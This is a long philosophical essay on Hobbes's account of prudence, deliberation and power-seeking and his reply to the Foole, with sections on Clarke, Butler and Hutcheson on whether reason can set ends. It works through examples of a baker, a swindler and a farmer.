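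Modern writers often use "Hobbesian prudence" to mean calculating what will serve one's own interests in the long run. This merges two faculties that Hobbes kept apart, since for him prudence is looking ahead and reason is calculating with general terms. It also adds self-interest, which is part of neither. A person can, for example, foresee that a stranger will be hanged without having any stake in it.

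The modern usage has some basis in the eighth chapter, where Hobbes ties prudence more closely to purposes. He describes it there as the wit of a person who has a "designe in hand" and notices, better than most people would, how things contribute to it. But prudence in that chapter still depends on experience and memory, and the design could be unselfish, such as feeding the poor.

It is less clear how reason, as Hobbes defines it, could guide action. A reading guide from Pomona College distinguishes three interpretations. Jean Hampton and Stephen Darwall take Hobbesian reason to be instrumental, meaning that it identifies the means to satisfying one's desires. John Deigh reads the fifth chapter literally and takes reason to trace logical relations among defined terms. Bernard Gert identifies reason by its results, so that a person is rational if and only if he wants to preserve himself.

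The guide points out that the fifth chapter contains no example of reasoning that ends in an action or in a desire to act, which supports Deigh. But Hobbes also says there that science shows us how to produce an effect once its causes come within our power, so he did expect reasoning to supply people with means. The baker's conclusion about the roof fits both descriptions, since she reached it by following definitions and it will affect whether she signs.

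### Good, deliberation and will

Hobbes discusses desire in the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*, and the *Elements* contains an earlier version of the theory. In the *Elements*, he says that a thought is a motion in the head that continues to the heart, where it either helps or hinders the "vital motion" that keeps the body alive. If it helps, we feel pleasure and begin to move towards the object, which Hobbes calls appetite. If it hinders, we feel pain and begin to draw back, which he calls aversion, or fear when the harm is still to come. Each person calls what pleases him good and what displeases him evil. Since people's bodies differ, they disagree about good and evil, and Hobbes concludes that whatever is good must be good *to* somebody, so that even God's goodness is his goodness to us.

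Aristotle said that wickedness deceives people about what is best. Hobbes's definition seems to rule out this kind of mistake, and his account of repentance fits this. He defines repentance as the passion of someone who believes that what he did was not on the way to the end he wanted. The woman with the fake investment fund could therefore repent of trusting a careless accountant, but she could repent of wanting to be rich only if she found that riches were leading her away from something else she wanted. This comes close to the scope claim.

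Hobbes explains deliberation in a later chapter of *The Elements of Law*. External objects cause thoughts, and thoughts cause appetite and fear, which are the unnoticed first beginnings of our actions. When we act on a sudden impulse, the action immediately follows the first appetite. Otherwise, another thought arouses a contrary passion. Deliberation is this alternation of appetite and fear, for as long as the person can still either do the thing or not do it. Nobody can deliberate about the past, or about something he believes he cannot do.

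For Hobbes, the will is the last appetite or aversion in deliberation. The University of Western Ontario's lecture *Hobbes, Human Nature VII.1-2, XII, XI* explains that each new thought stops the motion begun by the previous one and starts an opposite motion, until one motion results in action.

Suppose the baker has until five o'clock to return the lease. She thinks of sleeping until six and picks up a pen. Then, exercising prudence, she remembers the two cafés and puts the pen down. She recalls that her first shop lost money for a year and then did well, and she wants to sign again. Next she reaches the clause about repairs, works out by reasoning that she would have to pay for the roof, and becomes afraid. She calls the landlord's agent, who agrees to strike out the clause, and she signs.

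Her will was her last appetite, the one that led directly to the signature. Signing ended the deliberation, since she could no longer refuse. If the agent had been out until after five, her fear about the roof would have come last, and her will would have been not to sign.

No separate faculty looks over the baker's appetites and chooses between them. Hobbes therefore lists "a free will" among his examples of absurd speech. A person can be free to do what she wants, but her wanting is not an agent that could be free or unfree. Prudence and reason each affected what the baker did by giving her something to want or to fear.

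### Passion, wit and craft

In the eighth chapter, *Of the Vertues Commonly Called Intellectual, and Their Contrary Defects*, Hobbes writes that thoughts are to desires "as Scouts, and Spies", which range abroad and find the way to the things desired. He is explaining why some people are cleverer than others, though out of context the remark sounds like a general statement that thinking serves desire. If the cause lay in the brain or the sense organs, he argues, people would differ as much in sight and hearing as they do in imagination and judgement. Since he thinks they don't, he concludes that the cause lies in their passions, above all in how strongly they want power, riches, knowledge and honour. He holds that someone who cares little for any of these may be harmless but cannot have much judgement. The *Elements* adds that people who live for bodily pleasure are dull, because such pleasure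 belongs to the present and gives them little interest in looking ahead.

This limits the possibility claim. Hobbes allows great skill to serve bad ends, but not just any end, because he thinks skill grows out of strong desires for things that take planning to get. On his theory, a brilliant strategist who wanted only to lie in the sun could not exist, since no desire would have led her to develop that skill. His argument for the theory is weak. The premise about eyesight is open to question because people's eyesight varies, and plenty of people care deeply about chess and remain bad at it. Still, the theory shows that Hobbes did not regard ability and ends as fully independent.

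In the same chapter, Hobbes defines craft as prudence with "unjust, or dishonest means" added. If the agent asks the baker what her takings were last year and she adds a third to the figure, she is being crafty. In a shorter-sighted version, which Hobbes calls *versutia* or shifting, a person escapes a present difficulty by getting into a greater one, "as when a man robs one to pay another". The woman with the fake fund does this when she pays her early savers out of later deposits.

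Hobbes thinks the crafty person has prudence and misuses it, whereas Aquinas thought craftiness was a vice that only resembled prudence. For Hobbes, then, an honest trader and a swindler can have the same ability, which brings him closer than Machiavelli to accepting the naming claim. He still uses "prudence" as a term of praise, since he counts it among the intellectual virtues, the abilities that people value and would like to have. But he is praising the ability, and he uses "craft" to blame the means.

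Even Hobbes's blame of craft has little to do with its victims. He calls craft a sign of pusillanimity, or smallness of spirit, because fear and want usually drive people to it. In the tenth chapter he says that a great and difficult action is honourable whether it is just or unjust, because honour consists only in the opinion of power. He notes that the ancient poets honoured Jupiter for his adulteries and Mercury for his thefts. Machiavelli had refused Agathocles a place among the most excellent men because of his crimes. By Hobbes's standard, the injustice of those crimes would not have counted against Agathocles's honour, although the trick he used to assemble his victims might have.

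### Why people with different ends all seek power

The tenth chapter, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, defines a person's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some powers are natural, such as strength, eloquence and prudence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, and people use these to acquire more power. Power tends to grow. For example, a reputation for power attracts people who need protection, and their support gives its holder more power.

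Hobbes's definition of power does not mention any particular good, so power is useful to anyone who wants anything in the future. The baker wants a second shop so that she can sleep, but its profits could also pay for her daughter's training or a lawsuit against the landlord.

In the eleventh chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes denies that there is any "utmost aim" or "greatest good" of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about. A person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. Felicity, his word for happiness, is a continual progress from one desired object to the next. People can still want things for their own sake, but getting any one of them never leaves a person with nothing more to want. Hobbes therefore has no counterpart to Machiavelli's ranking of glory above safety. On his account, a prince who prefers safety merely has different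 passions from one who prefers glory.

Hobbes argues that everyone seeks power. People want not only to enjoy a single moment but also to be sure of satisfying their future desires, whatever these turn out to be. Power is the means to future goods in general, so everyone has a reason to want some.

Hobbes needs a further premise, insecurity, to conclude that they will want more and more of it. A person cannot be sure of keeping his present power and means to live well "without the acquisition of more". The *Elements* helps to explain why. Hobbes says there that power is simply the excess of one person's power over another's, because one person's power resists another's. If a rival bakery doubles in size, our baker has less power than before, although nobody has taken anything from her. Hence Hobbes finds in all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only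 in death. Kings, who have the most power, still work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

The argument does not assume that people are greedy. Hobbes says that people do not always pursue more power because they hope for a more intense pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power. In this respect *Leviathan* improves on the *Elements*, which compares life to a race with no goal except being in front. A reader who doubts that everyone wants to win can still accept that nearly everyone wants to keep what they have. The argument is also an early form of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with different goals will seek similar means.

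How far it goes depends on how dangerous other people are. In a quiet town with honest courts, the baker might reasonably stop at two shops. Later in the same chapter, Hobbes says that people who love ease or fear wounds and death are inclined to obey a common power, and that lovers of ease thereby give up the protection they might have gained by their own efforts. They want power on their side but are content for somebody else to hold it. So the argument shows that people with very different ends will want security and resources, but leaves open whether they will compete for them or obey someone who provides them. Hobbes's politics depends on many of them choosing to obey.

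### Whether this deliberation leaves room for judgement

If deliberation is a series of passions and the last one determines what a person does, it is hard to see what her judgement contributes. Abizadeh (2017) reports in *Hobbes on Mind* that readers usually take Hobbesian deliberation to be passive in this way, and unresponsive to what people judge they have reason to do. Suppose the baker spends the afternoon on her sums and concludes that the shop will probably fail. At five minutes to five a friend rings to congratulate her, and she is so pleased that she signs. Hobbes has to say that this last appetite was her will, and her considered judgement seems to have been only another passing thought.

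Van Apeldoorn, in *Reconsidering Hobbes's Account of Practical Deliberation*, replies that for Hobbes "mental discourse", the trains of thought described in the third chapter, partly constitutes deliberation. On this view, the baker's memories of the cafés are as much a part of her deliberation as the fear they cause, and they supply the judgement and reflection that critics have found missing. Abizadeh (2018), in *Mind, Action, and Reasoning*, also opposes the usual reading, arguing that Hobbesian deliberation and action can respond reflectively to practical reasoning.

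Hobbes's remarks on indecision give them some support. He says that if it is still not "manifest what is best to be done" when the time for action comes, the difference between the motives on each side must be small. He evidently expects deliberation to make clear, in most cases, what is best. In the *Elements* he also says that when good and evil consequences are linked in a chain, we call the whole chain good if it contains more good than evil. To judge that, a person has to consider the consequences together, which involves more than a succession of impulses.

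Part of the dispute depends on what a passion is. Bobier, in *Rethinking Thomas Hobbes on the Passions*, notes that scholars disagree about whether Hobbesian passions are a kind of thought. If they are, then a series of passions is a series of thoughts. Bobier argues that passions are appetites or aversions, not thoughts, and that imagining some future good or harm causes them. Even on this view, the imagining must come before the passion, so van Apeldoorn can still count the imagining as part of deliberation.

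These replies make a good case that Hobbes's deliberators think about what they are doing, but they don't fully deal with the baker's telephone call. Her judgement could affect her action only by arousing appetite or fear, and a well-timed pleasant feeling can outweigh a sound judgement that arouses little of either. Hobbes therefore accepts the motivation claim, but he does not require the desire to exist beforehand, because on his theory a thought can produce a new desire by its effect on the heart.

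Abizadeh (2018), in *Subjectivism, Instrumentalism, and Prudentialism about Reasons*, also denies that Hobbes put people's ends beyond criticism, and attributes to him two sets of objective precepts. One requires people to take the means to the ends they have reason to pursue, and the other requires them to care for their own continuing good, or felicity. What the precepts require depends on the evidence a person has, so the baker would have been at fault for ignoring the failed cafés even if her shop had prospered. Someone who cared nothing for her own future would also be at fault, even if her carelessness frustrated none of her desires. If Abizadeh is right, Hobbes rejects the scope claim, because he allows rational criticism of a person whose ends leave out her own lasting good.

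Hobbes's psychology does not establish this by itself. Hobbes holds that people try to secure their future and that they call good whatever pleases them, but neither claim gives a reason why someone who lacked concern for the future ought to have it. The best evidence for Abizadeh's reading comes from the laws of nature, which Hobbes presents as dictates of reason about how to preserve oneself.

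## Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Hobbes thought that anyone who reasoned correctly about how to stay alive would conclude that he should keep his agreements. If Hobbes was right, skill in serving one's own ends would be enough to make a person act justly, and injustice would be a kind of miscalculation. In *Leviathan* he defends this view against an opponent he calls the Foole, who thinks that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits the person who breaks it.

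### Laws of nature as conclusions about survival

The argument begins in the fourteenth chapter, where Hobbes defines a law of nature as "a precept or general rule, found out by reason", which forbids a person to do what would destroy his life or take away the means of preserving it. Where there is no government, each person may do whatever he judges necessary to survive. Anything might be useful against an enemy, so everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. Nobody is safe in that condition, however strong or wise he is.

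The first law of nature is therefore that people should seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. The second is that a person should give up his right to everything if others will do the same, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Hobbes says nobody is bound to give up this right alone, because doing so would make him prey to others.

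The third law, in the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, is that people should perform their covenants. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party will do his part later, and the other has to trust him. Hobbes defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, so where people have made no covenants, nothing they do to one another is unjust.

Hobbes then derives laws requiring gratitude, pardon, fair arbitration and more, but says that people call all these rules "laws" improperly. They are "conclusions, or theorems" about what helps people preserve themselves, whereas a law in the strict sense is the word of someone with the right to command. He adds that the same theorems are properly called laws if we consider them as delivered in the word of God, and in chapter 26 he says they actually become laws once a commonwealth is settled.

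### The Foole's objection and Hobbes's reply

The Foole "hath said in his heart, there is no such thing as justice", and also that there is no God. He admits that people make covenants and accepts that breaking them can be called unjust. But he thinks each person has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so he doesn't see why breaking a covenant should be against reason when it benefits the person who breaks it. His principle that "those actions are most reasonable, that conduce most to their ends" is a compact statement of the instrumental conception.

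The Foole is most confident that injustice can be reasonable when the gain is very large. An heir who kills his father to get the crown may have acted unjustly, but once he is king he can ignore both what people say about him and what they might do to him. Hobbes complains that by such reasoning "successful wickedness hath obtained the name of virtue", a remark that would fit some of Machiavelli's praise of Agathocles.

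In *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, Abizadeh finds an earlier version of the challenge in the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. Writing in 1625, Grotius had the ancient sceptic Carneades argue that people adopted laws only for convenience, so the laws no longer bind anyone they begin to disadvantage. Abizadeh points out in *On Arash Abizadeh*, an online colloquium about his book, that Hobbes shares the Foole's premise that reason dictates to every person his own good. Hobbes therefore could not simply answer that cheating is wrong whatever its consequences.

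One of Hobbes's examples of a binding covenant shows how his reply works. He says that a prisoner of war whose captor trusts him to pay a ransom is obliged to pay it, even where there is no government. Suppose raiders capture a farmer in such a place, and their chief lets him go in return for a promise to send silver by spring. Once home, the farmer is safe behind a wall that he and his neighbours defend together, and he wonders whether to send the silver.

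Hobbes limits his dispute with the Foole to cases in which one party has already performed or there is a power to enforce performance. If neither side has performed and nobody can enforce the agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, so refusing to go first isn't unjust. The chief has already released the farmer, so their case falls within the dispute.

Hobbes also says that good luck cannot make a choice reasonable. If keeping the silver was likely to destroy the farmer, as far as he could foresee, then keeping it was foolish, even if the chief happens to die and nobody ever asks for the money.

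Finally, Hobbes argues that breaking a covenant is likely to destroy the person who does it. In a condition of war nobody can defend himself alone, so the farmer and his neighbours rely on each other for defence. By keeping the silver, he declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive people who have helped him. If the neighbours understood this, they would throw him out and he would die. If they let him stay, they do so by mistake, and he can't reasonably rely on such mistakes to keep him safe.

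Hobbes gives the heir to the throne a similar answer. The heir cannot reasonably expect his rebellion to succeed, and if it does, he has taught others how to overthrow him.

Hobbes argues in this reply that the Foole has misjudged the consequences. He does not say that the Foole has the wrong ends, or that the Foole's own benefit is the wrong test. He even explains "against reason" as "against the benefit" of the person who has to perform.

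### When a secret breach would pay

The last step of the reply works only if the neighbours are likely to find out that the farmer never sent the silver. He could lie and tell them that he did. The chief would know the truth, but he lives two days' ride away and nobody inside the wall would believe him.

Suppose the farmer would gain 10 by keeping the silver if his neighbours never learned of it, and lose 100 if they did. If *p* is the chance that they find out, his expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is positive whenever *p* is below 10/110, about 9 per cent. If he thinks the chance is 5 per cent, his expected gain from cheating is 4.5.

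Hobbes would say that 100 is far too low, because expulsion probably means death. If the loss is 10,000, the farmer should cheat only if the chance of discovery is below 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent. A larger loss lowers this threshold but never removes it, and a larger gain raises it. If the prize is a crown worth 10,000 and he would also lose 10,000 by failing, the attempt is worthwhile whenever it is more likely to succeed than to fail. Gregory Kavka made the general point that right reason favours the breach if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain is large enough. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) considers this the most compelling objection.

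Hobbes could avoid this by treating death as infinitely bad, so that no finite gain could justify any risk of it. But then the farmer couldn't safely pay the ransom either, since the chief might spend it on weapons for the next raid.

Hobbes could also insist that nobody can count on going undetected, and his remark about other people's mistakes suggests that he believed this. But it seems false. The woman with the fake investment fund chose savers who disliked asking questions because she could predict their mistake. Hume later used the term "sensible knave" for someone who generally keeps the rules but looks out for exceptions like these.

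Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, argues that Hobbes knew he had no answer to the person who cheats in secret. According to Kiesselbach, Hobbes held in his earlier books that someone who sincerely wills an agreement physically necessitates himself to carry it out, so he had to worry about insincere promises but not about sincere ones that people later break. By the time of *Leviathan* he had given up this idea and needed to give people a reason to keep their word. Kiesselbach also notes that the Latin edition of 1668 omits the English text's words about the covenant-breaker declaring that he thinks his breach reasonable. He takes this as a sign that Hobbes had seen the weakest point in his argument and wanted to hide it.

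The cut is suggestive, but Hobbes could have had another reason for it, such as wanting the argument to cover people who keep their opinions to themselves. Kiesselbach's stronger point is that the reply fails against a breach nobody will discover, which is true whether or not Hobbes noticed.

### Attempts to repair the reply

Kinch Hoekstra defends Hobbes by arguing that he wants to show only that it is irrational to break covenants openly, or so blatantly that one might as well have announced it. On this reading the reply succeeds, but it gives the farmer no reason not to cheat in secret. Peter Hayes objects that the silent Foole is the only one worth arguing against.

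Other defenders question how the odds are calculated. Kiesselbach reports Stephen Darwall's argument that people in the state of nature face uncertainty rather than measurable risk, so the farmer cannot justifiably put the chance of discovery at 5 per cent. Kavka thought that Hobbesian agents should choose general rules of action and set aside ordinary calculations of interest where disaster is possible. This is sensible advice for someone who would have to trust his whole family never to mention the silver. It is less convincing for Robson's example of a man with three months to live, who can cheat on a contract undetected and spend the money on something that matters to him. Robson concedes that this man seems to act prudently, and limits his own defence of Hobbes to people with a long future.

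Robson's defence also counts guilt against cheating. If the farmer would feel guilty whether or not anyone found out, and avoiding that guilt is worth 4 to him, the threshold falls from about 9 per cent to about 5.5. If avoiding it is worth more than 10, cheating is never worthwhile, even in perfect secrecy. Robson adds that someone who becomes hardened to guilt will cheat more often and so will probably get caught. Taking a 5 per cent risk twenty times does give a 64 per cent chance of being discovered at least once. But if each breach is worth the risk on its own, so is the series, unless success makes the cheat careless or raises the stakes.

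Of these repairs, only guilt can remove the threshold altogether, but guilt doesn't come from skill in choosing means. A farmer with no conscience could calculate just as well and would keep the silver.

Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, suggests that Hobbes was working towards a different idea, which he never fully developed. It can be prudent for a person to prevent himself from being fully prudent later. The chief will release the farmer only if he believes that the silver will come. If the chief is a good judge of character, he will keep a prisoner who would cheat once home and release one who has made himself unable to cheat, so the farmer has a selfish reason to become a man of his word.

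This advantage of being trustworthy doesn't depend on anyone discovering a breach afterwards, but it does depend on the chief being able to tell honest prisoners from good actors. It also justifies *becoming* the sort of person who pays more directly than it justifies paying. Once the farmer is home, he gains nothing more by sending the silver. He sends it because he can no longer treat the question as one of advantage. On Lovett's reading, Hobbes can remain an instrumentalist, but people then have instrumental reasons to develop a character that sometimes leads them to set such reasons aside.

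### Whether Hobbes was an instrumentalist

Hobbes's laws of nature are so ambiguous that scholars have reached no general consensus on what his moral theory is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. The instrumentalist reading takes Hobbes literally when he calls the laws "theorems". Rutherford, in *Hobbes on Moral Virtue and the Laws of Nature*, points out that reason for Hobbes is only reckoning, so the laws cannot move our appetites directly, as commands of reason. On one explanation he considers, the laws influence people by showing them that certain conduct is necessary for peace and survival, which they already desire. On this kind of instrumentalist view, a man who did not care whether he lived could understand every law of nature and ignore them all without making a mistake.

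At the other extreme, A. P. Martinich thinks that the laws of nature oblige us because God commands them. If so, Hobbes was not an instrumentalist about moral obligation. But in this passage Hobbes answers an atheist without relying on God's commands. He also argues that the hope of a reward in heaven cannot justify rebellion, because nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death.

Two other interpretations separate a person's obligations from his advantage without bringing in God. Peacock (2010) argues in *Obligation and Advantage in Hobbes' Leviathan* that the two are distinct concepts for Hobbes, although they always coincide in fact. On this reading, the farmer owes the silver because he promised it, and Hobbes then tries to show the Foole that paying is also good for him. Worsnip goes further in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, arguing that people have only selfish reasons to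 enter a covenant, but that once they have done so in a commonwealth, their obligation can require them to act against their own interests.

If Peacock is right, the numerical example shows only that Hobbes has lost one way of persuading the farmer to pay his debt, not that the farmer is free of it. If Worsnip is right, Hobbes was an instrumentalist only about people who have not yet covenanted. Both readings fit Hobbes's remark that breaking a covenant is like contradicting what one said at the beginning, since a contradiction is a fault even if it does no harm. Worsnip's reading fits the reply to the Foole less well than Peacock's, because Hobbes there treats "against reason" and "against the benefit" of the person as the same thing. If Hobbes believed that a covenant creates a reason independent of benefit, we would expect him to say so in that reply, but he doesn't.

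Abizadeh's prudentialist reading, on which reason requires people to care for their own lasting good, fits that passage better. In his introduction to the colloquium, Abizadeh says that Hobbes recognised two kinds of obligation. The laws of nature oblige people to look after themselves, and someone who fails to do so deserves criticism but owes nobody an apology. A covenant creates an obligation *to* somebody, who may demand performance. Prudence and justice recommend the same actions, but prudence does not explain why the farmer owes the chief anything.

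Michael LeBuffe objected that if Hobbes had based natural law on a principle that people should pursue their own good, he would have stated it. Abizadeh replies that Hobbes built that principle into the definition of a law of nature, which forbids people to destroy themselves and makes no exception for those who want to. Chapter 15 provides further support, because Hobbes says there that the law of nature also forbids drunkenness and other intemperance, and he makes no exception for people who prefer drink to a long life.

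Hobbes's law about revenge is harder to classify. He says that hurting someone for a past wrong, with no future good in view, is "contrary to reason". Many people want revenge for its own sake, so he seems to be condemning a final end, which would contradict the scope claim. But one of his grounds is that an end must always lie in the future, so such revenge has no end at all. Another, which an instrumentalist could easily accept, is that such revenge tends to start wars.

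Abizadeh's reading seems the best supported, because the definition prohibits self-destruction without mentioning what anyone wants. On this reading, Hobbes is less of an instrumentalist than his reputation suggests, but he is not much closer to Aristotle on justice, because the only end that reason requires is the agent's own good. A farmer who cares about his own future as he should, but cares nothing for the man who released him, satisfies that requirement.

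### Just actions and just people

A few paragraphs after his reply to the Foole, Hobbes addresses the question of whether skill is enough for justice more directly, when he distinguishes just actions from just people. If the farmer pays the ransom only because he fears his neighbours, his action is just and he is "guiltless". But he is not a just man, because he was guided by "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". A just man takes all the care he can to act justly, and would be ashamed to owe his comfort to fraud or a broken promise. Hobbes attributes this to a "nobleness or gallantness of courage", which he says is rare.

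Kiesselbach regards the passage as a slip, since Hobbes has just defended justice by its benefits and now faults people for keeping covenants because of those benefits. Abizadeh sees no inconsistency. The chief has a claim to the silver but not to the farmer's good intentions, so he can't complain if the farmer pays out of fear. The farmer's character is a separate matter, and the law of nature's guidance on it is for his own good. Abizadeh is probably right, since Hobbes draws the distinction openly and at some length.

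Even if the reply to the Foole had succeeded completely, it would have shown only that a skilful egoist would always *act* justly. Hobbes thought just people were too rare to build a state on, so he relied on fear. He wanted a sovereign to threaten covenant-breakers with a punishment greater than the benefit they expected from the breach. That would be enough if the sovereign caught them all, but if he caught only one in twenty, the loss from punishment would have to be more than nineteen times the gain.

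## Clarke, Butler and Hutcheson on whether reason can set ends

In his reply to the Foole, the only kind of reason Hobbes gave the farmer to pay his ransom was the farmer's own advantage. Three British philosophers of the early eighteenth century thought this account was incomplete. Samuel Clarke argued that reason also perceives what people owe one another. Joseph Butler argued that Hobbes had misunderstood how human motives relate to one another. Francis Hutcheson thought that reason only serves ends we already have, but that many of those ends are unselfish.

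### Clarke on injustice as a kind of contradiction

Clarke was an English clergyman who worked with Isaac Newton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, the Boyle Lectures he gave in 1704 and 1705 made him one of the best-known philosophers in England. He published the second set, on morality and religion, in 1706. Later editions, such as *A Discourse Concerning the Being and Attributes of God*, combine both sets. The title page names Hobbes as an opponent.

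Clarke thinks the relations between people make some ways of treating a person fitting and others unfitting, whatever anybody thinks or wants, just as one number is larger than another whatever anybody thinks or wants. If an innocent man's life is in my power, it is fitter that I save him than let him die, even if I have never promised him anything. Unlike Hobbes, Clarke thinks the fitness of an action is enough to make it a duty, apart from any covenant, command of God, reward or punishment.

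Clarke's comparison with mathematics is most useful in explaining his rule of equity. If one line equals a second, the second must equal the first. Similarly, if I judge it reasonable for another person to do something for me, I thereby judge it reasonable for me to do the same for him in a like case. Suppose the farmer had once released a prisoner in return for a promise of silver. He would have thought the prisoner ought to pay. If he now thinks he need not pay the raiders' chief, Clarke would compare him to someone who says that two and three equal five, but that five does not equal two and three.

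The rule allows for differences between people's positions. A magistrate should ask what reason and the public good would oblige him to accept as fair if he were the criminal. He should not ask what he would want in that position, since fear would make him want to go free.

Clarke says that to know what is right and do otherwise is to will "things to be what they are not and cannot be". The farmer knows his relation to the chief but acts as if it were different. Clarke therefore considers injustice as absurd as a contradiction, but he admits that the parallel with mathematics is incomplete. People who understand a proof cannot withhold their assent, but they can refuse to do what they see is right because they have free will.

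It is less clear how seeing what is fitting affects the will. Clarke says that the will follows the reason of the thing as naturally as the understanding accepts a proof, unless carelessness or passion interferes. His model is God, who lacks nothing and answers to nobody, yet always does what is fitting. This suggests that a person could act on a perception of fitness without any prior desire, which would contradict the motivation claim. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, notes that many philosophers read Clarke this way but considers the evidence far from conclusive. Clarke clearly rejects the scope claim, however, because he thinks reason can show a person that an end is wrong even if the person keeps pursuing it.

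On Clarke's view, an intelligent but wicked person condemns herself. The woman with the fake investment fund understands what she owes the savers, so she judges her own conduct to be wrong. As evidence, Clarke says that even the most hardened murderer would rather have the same profit without the crime, if he were sure to escape punishment either way. Clarke also points out that people who gain by someone's treachery still dislike the traitor. These observations are plausible, but they don't show that the reactions come from reason, since the murderer might simply find killing unpleasant.

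The equity argument has a larger gap. The farmer contradicts himself if he thinks that his prisoner *ought* to have paid but that he has no such duty in the same position. If he makes no judgements about what anybody ought to do, and merely wanted silver then and wants it now, his two wishes are consistent. Clarke would doubt that such a person exists, since oppressors cry out for justice as soon as someone robs them. Clarke may be right about oppressors, but this is an observation about human beings and lacks the certainty of geometry.

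Clarke also argues against Hobbes from Hobbes's own premises. If mutual destruction is so bad that people should make covenants to prevent it, it was already unreasonable for them to destroy one another before they made any. Hobbes could answer that each person had a reason to avoid his *own* destruction, but that this is not a reason to spare anyone else. Clarke also asks why anyone should keep a covenant if nothing was obligatory before it, and Hobbes would find that harder to answer.

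### Butler on the strength and authority of motives

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), Butler reached conclusions close to Clarke's by a different method. In the preface he added to the second edition, he says that one can study morals by examining the abstract relations of things, as Clarke did, or by examining what human nature is like. He calls the first method "the most direct formal proof", but mostly uses the second because he thinks it more likely to satisfy a fair-minded person.

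Butler first separates self-love from the particular passions. Self-love is a cool, general concern for one's own happiness. A particular passion aims at a specific thing, such as food, esteem, or another person's good or harm. Butler illustrates the difference with two men. One rushes into certain ruin to satisfy a present desire, and nobody would call his motive self-love. The other does laborious work for a great reward without knowing what it will be, so he has no particular object in view and must be acting from self-love.

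Self-love also depends on the passions. People are happy when they get things they already have some appetite or affection for, so someone with no particular desires could do nothing for his own happiness except avoid pain. Compassion is therefore no more selfish than hunger, since both are the person's own desires but neither has his general happiness as its object.

Hobbes explained goodwill as delight in using one's power. Butler replies that people often wish someone a good that they cannot provide, and are glad when a third person provides it. Love of power doesn't explain that gladness. He adds that if Hobbes were right, goodwill and cruelty would be the same motive, since a person can show his power equally well by helping or by hurting.

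Butler also denies that people are too self-interested. He says they sacrifice their greatest known interest every day to curiosity, love, hatred or a passing fancy. His main example is dissolute people, who neglect everyone who depends on them and also ruin themselves, often knowing beforehand that they will. He thinks people would avoid many vices if they regularly worked out what would make them happiest in this life and then pursued it. He doesn't think this would make them virtuous, but he regards self-love as a much better guide than passion. If he is right, even a perfect reply to the Foole would have changed less than Hobbes hoped, because many people who accepted it would still break their word on impulse.

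Butler's best-known argument is that the strength of a motive differs from its authority. When bait lures an animal into a trap, the animal follows its strongest appetite, and Butler says it acts according to its nature. If a man foresees the same certain ruin and takes the bait anyway, he also follows his strongest desire, but Butler thinks his action is unnatural, meaning that it does not suit the kind of creature he is.

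Butler then asks what makes the man's action unnatural. It cannot be merely that he went against self-love, a part of his nature, because refusing the bait would have gone against another part, his appetite. He also followed his strongest desire, so going against that cannot be the explanation either. Butler concludes that self-love must be superior to appetite in some way other than strength. He compares this to the difference between power and authority in a state, where a usurper may have all the soldiers and still have no right to rule.

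He makes the same claim for conscience, by which he means the capacity to reflect on one's motives and actions and approve or disapprove of them. Judging and directing our desires is part of what conscience is, so it is not just another desire that sometimes wins and sometimes loses. If it had as much power as authority, he says, it "would absolutely govern the world".

The argument about the bait is persuasive, since nearly everyone would agree that the man was a fool. The extension to conscience is weaker. Butler relies heavily on the fact that conscience seems to have authority, but it could seem so without having any. Butler could answer that a person who asks which of his motives he ought to act on is already reflecting on them, as conscience does. But a cool egoist can ask the same question and answer it on the basis of self-love.

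It is also uncertain how Butler ranks conscience against self-love. In the third sermon, he calls both superior principles and says that they always agree if we understand our true happiness, mostly in this life and completely after God's judgement. In the preface he considers a sceptic who doubts this. He argues that nobody can be certain that vice will benefit him, whereas the verdict of conscience is certain, so the obligation to follow conscience cancels the uncertain obligation of self-interest. The farmer, who thought discovery unlikely, might reply that he makes every other decision on worse odds. Butler would do better to say that the authority of conscience never depended on the odds, which is what his comparison with a state implies.

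For Butler, the fraudster's mind is like a state ruled by a usurper. Her skill doesn't make this any better, just as competence doesn't make a usurper legitimate. He rejects the scope claim because he thinks reflection can condemn what she pursues as well as how she pursues it. He doubts that anyone loves injustice for its own sake, and thinks even the worst people would get what they want innocently if that were just as easy. He can imagine something worse, "disinterested cruelty", which he calls the utmost possible depravity.

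This criticism applies only to people who have a conscience. Butler says that animals act in accordance with their whole nature when they follow their instincts, since nothing in them seems to require anything else. A clever creature with self-love but no conscience could presumably cheat whenever cheating benefited it without violating its nature. Clarke's argument would still apply to this creature, because he thought that every rational being should do what is fitting.

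### Hutcheson on exciting and justifying reasons

Hutcheson thought that Clarke's followers had never explained what it means for an action to agree with reason. He discusses this in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, the second part of *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728). Tilley argues that in much of the discussion Hutcheson is answering Gilbert Burnet, a follower of Clarke who had criticised him in letters to the *London Journal* in 1725.

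Hutcheson defines reason as the power of finding out true propositions. He argues that there are as many truths about robbery as about protecting property. For example, it is true that protecting property encourages industry and that robbery discourages it. So agreement with truth cannot by itself distinguish good actions from bad ones.

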